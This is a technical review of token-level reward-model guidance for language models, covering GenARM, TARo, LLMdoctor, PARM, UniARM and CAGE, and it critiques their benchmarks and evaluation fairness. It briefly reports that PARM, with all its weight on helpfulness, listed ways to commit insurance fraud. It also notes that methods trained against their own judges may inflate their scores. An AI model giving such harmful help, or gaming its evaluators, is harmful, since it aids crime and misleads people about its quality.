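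Rai and colleagues tried two pairs of models. In one, the reward model started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, and it guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the other, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model guided Qwen-2.5-3B. They tested the pairs on MATH500, the 500 competition problems used in earlier comparisons; MedXpertQA, which contains difficult medical questions; and AlpacaEval, scored by length-controlled win rate. For GenARM, they gave the base model and the reward model equal weight throughout.

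| Base model | Method | MATH500 (%) | MedXpertQA (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No guidance | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| | Reward model alone | 47.2 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| | GenARM, equal weights | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| | TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | No guidance | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| | Reward model alone | 24.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| | GenARM, equal weights | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
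| | TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

GenARM raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 by 17 points, but the reward model alone scored only 2 points lower than the guided Llama, a difference within the sampling error for 500 problems. The reward model was a DeepSeek model that had learned to solve mathematical problems before its preference training. Rai and colleagues do not report results with the original DeepSeek model as the guide, a comparison that would show how much the preference data contributed.

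On AlpacaEval, guidance lowered Llama's win rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. The reward model was trained only on mathematics and was very poor at chat, so a user who knew the task in advance would have turned guidance off. The result matters for a service that uses one setting for every kind of request.

It also shows a drawback of having no reference model, since the rule passes on all the reward model's tendencies along with its learned preferences. This probably explains the Qwen result as well, where a reward model that solved only 24.2% of the problems lowered the accuracy of a base model that solved 60.8%. Rai and colleagues suggest that guidance may fail when the reward model is much weaker than the base model. Zhou and colleagues had improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct with far weaker models, but their search used log-ratios, and the large model generated all the text.

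The medical scores are too low to be very informative. The example questions that Rai and colleagues print each have ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%.

#### A learned weight for each token

TARo replaces the fixed weight with one that changes at every token. A small network called a router takes the logits of both models as input and outputs a weight $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The software then mixes the logits:

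$$z_{\text{guided}} = (1-\alpha_t)\,z_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,z_{\text{reward}}.$$

A weight of 0 leaves the base model unchanged, and a weight of 1 uses the reward model alone. Rai and colleagues froze both language models and trained the router to make the mixture predict reference answers as accurately as possible. They used 1,000 examples from the mathematical dataset and 1,000 from UltraFeedback. In some versions, the loss also penalised weights near one half, which pushed the weights towards 0 or 1.

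Mixing logits multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, as GenARM does. With equal weights, the mixture is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{base}}\,\pi_r}$. Rai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and gives $\pi_{\text{base}}\,\pi_r$, GenARM's rule at a strength of 1. Because the two weights add up to one, mixing a model with an identical copy of itself would change nothing, so sharper probabilities cannot explain the differences from the unguided model, though they might in the main GenARM test.

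But the paper also gives another formula for the final step, which mixes probabilities instead of logits:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\pi_r.$$

A reward model can nearly eliminate a token when the formula mixes logits, but not when it mixes probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and the reward model gives them 0.01% and 99.99%. With equal weights, mixing probabilities leaves the first token with a 25% chance, while mixing logits leaves it with 1%.

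Rai and colleagues describe GenARM as adding probabilities, although the original rule multiplies them. Their diagram and their discussion of the router both refer to logits, so they probably mixed logits in the experiments. If they mixed probabilities instead, the GenARM rows in the table would be results for a different method.

#### How much the router helps

TARo scored 5 points higher than GenARM on MATH500 with Llama and 8 points higher with Qwen. On AlpacaEval, it also raised Llama's score above the unguided model's, but Qwen's score was still 12 points below. The training data for TARo's router included UltraFeedback examples, so the router could learn to reduce the reward model's influence on chat, while GenARM's weight stayed at one half for every task. A fairer baseline would have used the best fixed weight for each task, chosen on separate data. Rai and colleagues did vary the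 fixed weight, and found that the best value differed considerably between tasks and model families.

The gain for Qwen depends on the router's settings. Five versions scored between 59.8% and 64.8% on MATH500, and four of them were within about a point of the unguided model's 60.8%. The main table reports only the best of the five. If that version was chosen by its test score, 64.8% probably overstates what the method would achieve on new problems.

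With Llama, a version with one weight for each prompt solved 33.2% of the problems, against 49.6% for the version with one weight for each token. Rai and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs control at every token. But a fixed weight of one half reached 49.2%, and the prompt-level router could have chosen that weight for every prompt. The prompt-level version scored close to the unguided model's 32.0%, so training probably left its weights too low. On AlpacaEval, it did better than the token-level version, scoring 22.1% against 18.7%.

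The router's weights follow a sensible pattern. In Qwen's solutions, the reward model had most influence on words that organise the reasoning, such as "Step", "cases" and "Evaluate", and the base model on words from the problem itself, such as "students", "profit" and "houses". In one problem about compound interest, the unguided Llama model left out two of the three deposits and answered 32.2%. The reward model set up the right equation but did not finish solving it. The mixture finished the calculation and gave the correct answer, 10%.

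The same router also improved results on MATH500 when Rai and colleagues moved it to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B without retraining. It takes logits over the vocabulary as input, so it can work with any model that shares that vocabulary.

The comparison between TARo and majority voting is harder to interpret. Voting takes the most common of several answers and normally improves accuracy. Here, voting over eight answers from Qwen-2.5-3B gave 56.4% accuracy, below the 60.8% for a single answer from the same model. TARo's lead over voting may therefore come partly from a poor baseline.

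### Training on scores for individual tokens

LLMdoctor, the method of Shen and colleagues, bases its token scores on the gap between a token's log-probabilities under the helpful and the lazy instructions. The larger the gap, the more important the token. If $\Delta_t$ is the size of the gap and $\bar\Delta$ its average over the response, the importance is

$$S_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_t}{0.5\,\bar\Delta}\right).$$

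Tokens with an importance of 0.5 or less get a score of zero. The others get $+S_t$ if annotators preferred the response and $-S_t$ if they rejected it. The guiding model then learns to favour text with high scores. For every stretch of every response, its training loss penalises any difference between the log-probability of the stretch and the change in a quantity computed from the scores and a learned value.

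The filter is meant to concentrate the reward on the tokens that matter, but it removes only tokens whose gap is less than about 27% of the average. The sign of each score still comes from the whole response, so a useful detail in a rejected answer gets a strongly negative score if the helpful instructions make it much more likely.

#### Results and the GenARM comparison

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B-SFT, judged by GPT-4o, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM, counting ties as half a win. Both scores exceed 50% by about four times the sampling error. The loss over stretches of text and the overall training scheme mattered most. Without that loss, the score against DPO fell to 53.2%. It fell to 52.8% when Shen and colleagues instead trained the guiding model by simple regression on the log-probability gaps.

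They also report GenARM's results against the other methods, which could have served as a replication of the original test. But the loss rates are almost identical to the ones that Xu and colleagues had published:

| GenARM against | Lost (%), original test, judged by GPT-4 | Lost (%), later test, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.11 | 45.11 |
| ARGS | 26.44 | 26.45 |
| Transfer-Q | 27.89 | 27.79 |
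| CARDS | 40.11 | 39.71 |

Two separate samples of 300 prompts would typically give loss rates about 3 points apart. Even with the same prompts, newly generated answers and a different judge would normally change the rates by more than these amounts, so the later figures should not count as independent evidence for GenARM.

The settings for the rival methods are also unclear. Shen and colleagues say in one place that they trained DPO for one pass with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but elsewhere they give three passes and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for all the baselines. Researchers rarely put as much effort into a rival's method as into their own, so another group needs to confirm LLMdoctor's lead.

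In a repeat of the Tulu2 test, a guiding model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than DPO at every base model size. With the largest base model, the length-controlled win rates were 82.5% for the guiding model and 82.0% for DPO, too close to distinguish with 805 prompts. The result still supports the finding that a small model can provide most or all of the benefit of tuning a large one.

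#### Diversity and the proposed ceiling

Shen and colleagues also measured the diversity of the generated text. DPO's text was the least diverse, and GenARM's was less diverse than that of ARGS or LLMdoctor. Sharper probabilities would reduce GenARM's diversity, but the measurement does not show whether they were the cause. The paper gives LLMdoctor's diversity as 0.47 in one analysis and 0.88 in another, so the diversity figures need checking.

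LLMdoctor's theoretical objection to GenARM is weaker than its experimental evidence. The paper proves that as guidance strength grows without limit, the guided model always picks the reward model's most probable token, and concludes that the reward model's ability limits the result. There is no such limit at ordinary strengths. In tests by Rai and colleagues, guided Qwen solved 56.4% of the problems with a reward model that solved 24.2% alone. The proof also applies to LLMdoctor, which combines probabilities by the same rule.

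### Describing images

Models that answer questions about images often mention things that are not there. Chen and colleagues used a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters to reduce these errors. They built its preference data without human annotators, by merging answers generated from altered copies of each image and labelling the merged answer as preferred over an ordinary one. When GPT-4o compared the two, it favoured the merged answer for 97% of questions from one dataset and 85% from another.

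The table includes three of their measures. CHAIR is the share of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and MM-Vet tests a range of skills. SeVa fine-tunes the base model with DPO, while Critic-V uses a second model to criticise each answer.

| Base model | Method | CHAIR (%, lower is better) | POPE | MM-Vet |
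|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No guidance | 48.8 | 85.9 | 30.5 |
| | SeVa | 20.5 | 86.7 | 37.2 |
| | Token-level guidance | 20.3 | 91.7 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No guidance | 48.3 | 85.9 | 35.4 |
| | SeVa | 23.6 | 87.4 | 41.0 |
| | Token-level guidance | 23.5 | 92.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No guidance | 37.1 | 91.3 | 61.8 |
| | Critic-V | 18.1 | 95.9 | 64.4 |
| | Token-level guidance | 10.5 | 96.1 | 65.0 |
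| DeepSeek-VL2 | No guidance | 41.3 | 88.8 | 52.8 |
| | Critic-V | 16.7 | 94.1 | 56.0 |
| | Token-level guidance | 12.5 | 94.7 | 57.3 |

Guidance more than halved the share of descriptions with invented objects (measured by CHAIR) for all four base models and added little generation time. With the LLaVA models, it matched fine-tuning on CHAIR and outperformed it on POPE. These results are useful because both benchmarks check answers against the image, so a judge's preferences about style or length cannot directly affect them.

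Length could still affect CHAIR indirectly, since a shorter description has fewer chances to mention an absent object. Chen and colleagues do not report the descriptions' length or the number of real objects in them. The gains were much smaller on some general tests. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions that require visual reasoning, rose from 62.0% to 62.3%.

Another possible explanation is that two models make fewer mistakes together than one. The reward model began as a vision-language model and could answer the questions itself, but Chen and colleagues do not report how it scores alone or how well it guides generation before preference training. Their rule multiplies the two models' probabilities, as GenARM does, although they describe the method as using the log-ratio between the reward model and the base model. The rule therefore does not subtract what the reward model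 had learned before preference training.

### Choosing the guidance strength

The results depend heavily on how strongly the reward model influences each token. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that the MM-Vet score rose from 30.3 without guidance to 39.0 at a strength of 0.6, then fell at higher strengths. Shen and colleagues tested LLMdoctor at strengths from 0.2 to 1.4 and found that its score against DPO peaked at 0.8, while diversity declined as strength increased. Both groups suggest that strong guidance restricts the base model too much.

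A strength that works for one reward model may be wrong for another, because the training constant $\beta_r$ affects the scale of the token scores. If training reaches the exact solution, the factor that guidance applies to a complete response is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x)^{1/\beta} \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_r\,\beta}\right).$$

The product $\beta_r\,\beta$ therefore acts as the penalty in the KL-regularised objective. Doubling $\beta_r$ would require doubling the guidance strength to get the same effect. In practice, training does not reach the exact solution, so developers still have to find the best guidance strength by experiment.

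This also makes the draw between GenARM and DPO in the main test harder to interpret. GenARM's settings, $\beta_r = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, correspond to a penalty of 0.05, while Xu and colleagues trained DPO with a penalty of 0.1. In theory, the lower penalty allowed GenARM to move further from the base model. The test compares only one setting of each method, and either might have won at its best setting.

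Later comparisons have a more obvious imbalance. Shen and colleagues tested LLMdoctor at several strengths on the HH-RLHF test set and used the best value, 0.8, for their main result on the same set. They left GenARM at 1.0, as in its original paper. The best of several noisy results tends to be slightly too high, so this procedure favors LLMdoctor. A fair comparison would tune every method on prompts outside the test set, with the same number of attempts for each.

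### The age of the base models

LLaMA-7B and the Tulu2 models date from 2023, and none of these four studies uses a base model released after early 2025. Xu and colleagues guided versions that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences, so the reward model could add information about preferences that they lacked. Developers now routinely train their models extensively on preferences before release, which leaves less for a small reward model to add.

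The Llama and Qwen models that Rai and colleagues tested had already had preference training. But the reward models were trained only on mathematics, so the results do not show what a reward model trained on general preferences would add. The closest evidence for chat comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that token-by-token guidance with log-ratios improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct little, if at all. Among models that had already had preference training, token-by-token guidance helped most clearly in mathematics and image description, where the reward model had learned to correct a specific weakness.

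## Guiding by several preferences at once

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and users weigh them differently. Autoregressive reward models suit this because a weighted sum of their rewards is still a sum of token scores. A developer can train one reward model for each aim, and the user can choose the weights at generation time.

### Weighted sums and multiplied probabilities

Suppose there are $k$ aims, with a reward model $\pi_i$ for each. The preference vector $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k)$ holds the user's weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The total reward is $\sum_i \alpha_i \log \pi_i(y \mid x)$, and the token rule becomes

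$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}.$$

Adding log-probabilities multiplies probabilities, so each reward model's distribution enters the product with its own exponent. A new preference vector changes only the exponents.

In the earlier example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", let the reward model be the harmlessness model, and add a second one for helpfulness. With $\beta = 1$, the last four columns show the guided probabilities for different weights on harmlessness, with the rest of the weight on helpfulness:

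| Token | Base model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Equal weights don't necessarily give the preferences equal influence, because the scale of each model's scores depends on its training constant $\beta_r$. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, so equal weights would in theory give harmlessness 50 times as much influence as helpfulness. The actual ratio is unknown, so users would have to find suitable weights by trial and error.

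Xu and colleagues tested the rule on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset whose prompts often invite harmful answers. They guided Alpaca-7B with one reward model for each aim. Their comparisons included rewarded soups and multi-objective reinforcement learning. The latter fixes the weights in advance and trains the base model on the weighted total, so it optimises for exactly the blend the user wants, but every new blend needs another training run.

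They also used the same reward models to guide Alpaca-65B. Later studies also guided Alpaca-65B and compared guidance with rewarded soups. They didn't repeat the comparison with multi-objective reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how close guidance comes to training for one particular blend of preferences.

### Two objections to separate reward models

Lin and colleagues first object that running a separate reward model for every aim takes too much computation, but in their test, replacing three models with one cut generation time by only about a fifth.

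Their second objection is that the reward models are trained separately, so their scores may conflict when the rule combines them. In the exact theory, separate training does no harm because rewards add, so two perfect reward models give the right total for any blend. Any harm must come from imperfect training, mismatched scales, or the token rule, which ignores how a response might continue.

The example with three tokens illustrates a possible conflict. At equal weights, the guided model begins with "Sure" 62% of the time and "Sorry" 29% of the time, so it might comply with some risky requests and refuse others, although the user wanted answers that are both safe and useful.

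### Hypervolume and mean inner product

To measure trade-offs, researchers generate answers at several preference vectors and average the answers' scores on each aim, so each vector gives one point. A point is Pareto-optimal if no other point is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto front.

Hypervolume measures the region that the front covers. With two aims, it is the area of all score combinations that lie above a fixed reference point and that at least one of the method's points equals or beats on both aims. Suppose that three preference vectors give these average scores:

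| Preference vector (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolume is 11. Without the middle point it would be 7, so the measure increases with good compromises as well as good extremes.

The mean inner product is the average of the last column, 3.67. If the method swapped its answers to the two extreme requests, giving harmless answers to users who asked for helpful ones and vice versa, the mean inner product would fall to 1.67. The hypervolume would stay at 11 because it doesn't depend on which request produced which point.

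Neither the mean inner product nor the hypervolume isolates how well a method follows the preference vector. A method that ignored the vector and always scored 4 on both aims would have a mean inner product of 4, higher than the responsive method in the table. Adding 10 to every score adds 10 to the mean inner product, so percentage changes in this measure mean little. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the units of the scores, so its values can be compared only within one test.

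A method that fully complies with half the requests and refuses the rest can also get the same average scores as one that writes a careful compromise every time.

### PARM: one reward model for every blend

PARM, the method of Lin and colleagues, trains a single reward model that takes the preference vector as an input. In LoRA, the addition to a layer's frozen weights $\theta_0$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

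$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. In the experiments, $W$ has eight rows and eight columns. One 4 × 4 block is the same for every user and is meant to capture what the aims have in common. A second 4 × 4 block depends on the preference vector through a linear layer, so it is a weighted sum of one learned block per aim. The remaining entries are zero.

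For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 numbers, while the small blocks for two aims contain 48. Switching to a different blend changes 16 numbers for each adapted matrix.

Lin and colleagues prove that, when $B$ and $A$ are fixed, $BWA$ can vary in $r^2$ independent directions, where $r$ is the number of rows in $W$, compared with $r$ for ordinary LoRA. For any one preference vector, $BW$ is another thin matrix, so ordinary LoRA with the same $r$ could represent the same change. The small matrix $W$ helps because the same $B$ and $A$ can serve many preference vectors.

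Each training step draws a random preference vector, computes the corresponding model parameters, and reduces the sum of the objectives' losses, weighted by the same vector. Over many steps, the model is trained on combinations of preferences from across the whole range.

PARM's joint loss also gives the model a different target from GenARM's weighted sum. Suppose response A leads response B by 3 in helpfulness reward, but B leads A by 6 in harmlessness reward. Annotators would choose A 95% of the time when judging helpfulness and 0.2% of the time when judging harmlessness. With equal weights, GenARM's sum puts A behind by 1.5, which corresponds to A winning 18% of comparisons. PARM's loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the two percentages, 48%. An overwhelming preference on one aim therefore counts for less in PARM, which could matter when that aim is to avoid serious harm.

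#### Results

Lin and colleagues compared PARM with rewarded soups, GenARM and MOD, which fine-tunes a copy of the base model for each aim and combines the copies' predictions at every token. For larger base models they used a version of MOD in which small tuned models guide a frozen large one. Alpaca-7B supplied the reward models for both safety tests. In the three-aim test, which added humour, reward models of 1.1 billion parameters guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives hypervolume, then mean inner product:

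| Method | Safety, Alpaca-7B | Safety, Alpaca-65B | Three aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 / 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MOD | 89.96 / 2.15 | 96.57 / 2.94 | 42.92 / 0.92 |
| GenARM | 99.34 / 0.80 | 114.76 / 1.81 | 44.38 / 0.93 |
| PARM | 113.38 / 2.59 | 121.73 / 3.46 | 82.12 / 1.42 |

With Alpaca-7B, GenARM had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups but the lowest mean inner product of any method. Its points clustered and left gaps along the front, so some requested blends were hard to obtain. PARM spread its points more evenly. Its lead over GenARM in hypervolume fell from 14% with Alpaca-7B to 6% with Alpaca-65B.

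Joint training alone explains little of PARM's gain in hypervolume. Lin and colleagues also trained a single reward model with an earlier design, SVD-LoRA, in which the preference weights appear only on the diagonal of the small matrix. Its hypervolume on the first safety test was 101.81, barely above GenARM's, and its mean inner product was 1.62. PARM's full design, with its shared block, accounts for most of the gain, though the extra pass over the safety data may also have helped.

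In the printed examples, changing the weights changes PARM's behaviour substantially. Asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM listed methods when all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it recommended accurate claims, valid documents and legal advice. With all the weight on harmlessness, it told the user not to commit fraud. If a service let users set the weights freely, they could switch off harmlessness, so the operator would need to set a minimum weight for it.

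### UniARM: scaling and shifting shared features

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM mixes up what its two blocks learn. The shared block may pick up features specific to one aim, and the block for separate aims may fail to capture what distinguishes those aims. They call this feature entanglement. UniARM instead computes one set of features for all aims, then adjusts them to suit the user.

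The adjustment starts from a short written description of each aim, such as a request for cheerful and amusing responses. The reward model's embedding layer turns each description into a vector, and the preference weights average these vectors into one. Small matrices then convert the average into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for every feature in a layer's output:

$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta.$$

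Here $h'$ holds the shared features, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a feature has the value 2, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3 change it to 3.3. In PARM, the part of the network that depends on preferences also reads the text and extracts its own features. In UniARM, the scale and shift depend only on the preference vector, so they stay the same from token to token. The software can fold them into the layer's weights before generation starts to avoid delay.

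Xie and colleagues add another loss to PARM's weighted sum during training. For each random preference vector, they score both responses in a pair on every aim, combine the scores with the user's weights, and label the response with the higher total as preferred. The reward model learns from these overall labels as well as from the labels for each aim.

They repeated the safety tests and ran a new three-aim test, in which reward models trained from Tulu2-7B guided Tulu2-13B. The cells again give hypervolume and mean inner product:

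| Method | Safety, Alpaca-7B | Safety, Alpaca-65B | Three aims, Tulu2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.68 / 1.78 | 111.72 / 1.99 | 97.37 / 1.07 |
| PARM | 108.95 / 2.75 | 120.85 / 3.52 | 119.16 / 1.21 |
| UniARM | 129.16 / 3.58 | 131.81 / 3.76 | 125.62 / 1.34 |

On the first safety test, UniARM improved on PARM by 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product. The respective gains were 9.1% and 6.8% with Alpaca-65B, and 5.4% and 10.7% with three aims. Without the overall labels, hypervolume on the first test was 123.53, so the new architecture accounted for nearly three quarters of the hypervolume gain. Scaling and shifting alone were not enough, since hypervolume fell to 99.52, below PARM's, when Xie and colleagues removed the trainable shared part.

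The difference in control shows in one example, a prompt asking how to vandalise a classroom. As the weight on harmlessness rises from 0 to 0.5, PARM's harmlessness score stays between −38 and −32, then jumps to −5.6 at a weight of 0.6 and 15.7 at 0.7. UniARM's score rises more gradually, from −44 to −16 as the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 6.0 at 0.6 and 8.9 at 0.7. A single chosen prompt cannot show how common such jumps are, but it illustrates a problem that averages over many prompts would smooth out.

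The repeated tests also indicate how stable the measurements are. GenARM's hypervolume with Alpaca-7B was within 2% of the earlier value, but its mean inner product rose from 0.80 to 1.78. The reported training settings were the same, although the maximum answer length was 512 tokens instead of 1,024. The 0.98 increase is larger than UniARM's 0.83 lead over PARM. It also nearly halves PARM's lead over GenARM, which weakens the evidence that separate reward models respond badly to the preference vector.

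### Aims as competing principals

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate reward models but combines them differently. Its method, CAGE, is based on a model from economics in which several parties, called principals, offer payments to influence one agent. In CAGE, each aim is a principal and the language model is the agent.

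At every token, each aim $j$ has a reward $q^j$ for each of the 50 candidates that the method considers. GenARM would multiply this reward by the user's weight $w^j$ and add it to the total. In CAGE, the principal instead chooses an incentive $y^j$ for each candidate, between zero and $w^j q^j$. If $Y$ is the sum of all the incentives, the agent chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}} \exp(Y/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how closely it follows the base model. A principal's payoff is

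$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(w^j q^j(a) - y^j(a)\big),$$

summed over the candidate tokens $a$. A larger incentive makes a favoured token more likely but costs the principal more when the agent chooses it. The software repeatedly finds each principal's best incentives while holding the others fixed, and stops when the incentives settle. At this equilibrium, no principal can gain by changing its own incentives alone.

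Chen and colleagues present the game as an alternative to collapsing several aims into a single score. However, they also prove that the equilibrium maximises one function:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; J\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \;-\; J\tau \max_a \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where $J$ is the number of aims and $Q = \sum_j w^j q^j$ is the ordinary weighted sum. The first two terms alone would give the familiar rule, $\pi_{\text{base}} \exp(Q/(J\tau))$. The last term penalises the largest proportional cut in any token's probability. In theory, then, the competition produces a weighted sum with different regularisation, which limits how strongly guidance can suppress a token.

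The safety results were much better than those of the other methods:

| Method | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume / mean inner product | Alpaca-65B: hypervolume / mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 / 0.513 | not tested |
| GenARM | 110.66 / 0.506 | 262.23 / 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.64 / 0.502 | 221.96 / 0.657 |
| CAGE | 261.26 / 0.795 | 356.32 / 0.828 |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains with Alpaca-7B as more than 200% in hypervolume and 150% in mean inner product, but the increases over the best rival in their table are 129% and 55%. PARM also scored below GenARM and MOD, although it ranked above them in tests by Lin and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, so its advantage may depend on details of training and decoding.

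Besides the game, CAGE and GenARM differ in their rewards and guidance strengths. CAGE's rewards are log-ratios between the reward model and the base model, while GenARM uses plain log-probabilities. When the base model is Alpaca-7B, the reward models also started from it, so CAGE subtracts tendencies that GenARM leaves in. With two aims and $\tau = 0.1$, the first two terms of CAGE's equilibrium function would apply the log-ratios at a strength of 5.

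Strength alone probably doesn't explain the gain. At $\tau = 0.4$, where the corresponding strength is 1.25, CAGE still had a hypervolume of 218.78, although that test used a different set of preference vectors. Comparing CAGE with a weighted sum of the same log-ratios, tuned to its best strength, would show whether the game adds anything. The theory also requires each incentive to lie between zero and $w^j q^j$. Log-ratios are often negative, which leaves no allowed value, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how their software handles those tokens.

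CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared with three aims. Its hypervolume was 7.26, against 7.17 for GenARM, and its mean inner product was 0.723, against 0.684. CAGE did clearly better when the user traded helpfulness against humour, but worse when the user traded harmlessness against humour. It is also slow, averaging 67.0 seconds per answer in the safety test, against 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM, because it solves a new game at every token.

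### What the automatic judges can hide

Open reward models score the answers in all three studies. The two judges for the safety tests came from the group that created the training dataset, so the guiding model and the judge may share a bias, perhaps towards long answers or stock refusals. The same risk arose when GPT-4 judged models trained on its own labels. In the classroom example, with all the weight on helpfulness, UniARM's long numbered list scored 14.4 for helpfulness and PARM's shorter paragraph scored 8.3. The higher score may reflect the extra ideas, the extra length or both.

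The humour scores give more reason for caution. Chen and colleagues print answers generated with all the weight on humour, in reply to a comment about repeating songs for babies. CAGE's answer included the line "90s, 80s, whatever. 20s? You got lucky there!" and received nearly the maximum score. GenARM's answer, full of emojis, scored about the same. The judge evidently gives high scores for a playful style, but those scores are a poor guide to whether people would find an answer funny.

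The problem is more direct when the reward models used for evaluation also help with training. Xie and colleagues write that open reward models label UniARM's training pairs, but in describing the safety experiment they write that the dataset provides labels for each aim. Either way, the overall labels for blends of aims must come from the reward models, because the dataset has none. UniARM was therefore trained partly on labels from the models that evaluate it, while PARM's training used no overall labels. Adding the loss on overall labels raised UniARM's hypervolume from 123.53 to 129.16, and some of the increase may reflect a closer match to those reward models rather than better answers.

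Chen and colleagues likewise say in their main text that the judges supply the initial rewards as well as the final scores, but in their appendix they say the rewards come from GenARM's models. If the main text is right, CAGE optimised the same scores used to evaluate it, and its large lead on the safety test would be much less impressive. Human ratings, or judges trained on unrelated data, would help separate real improvements from better agreement with these reward models.
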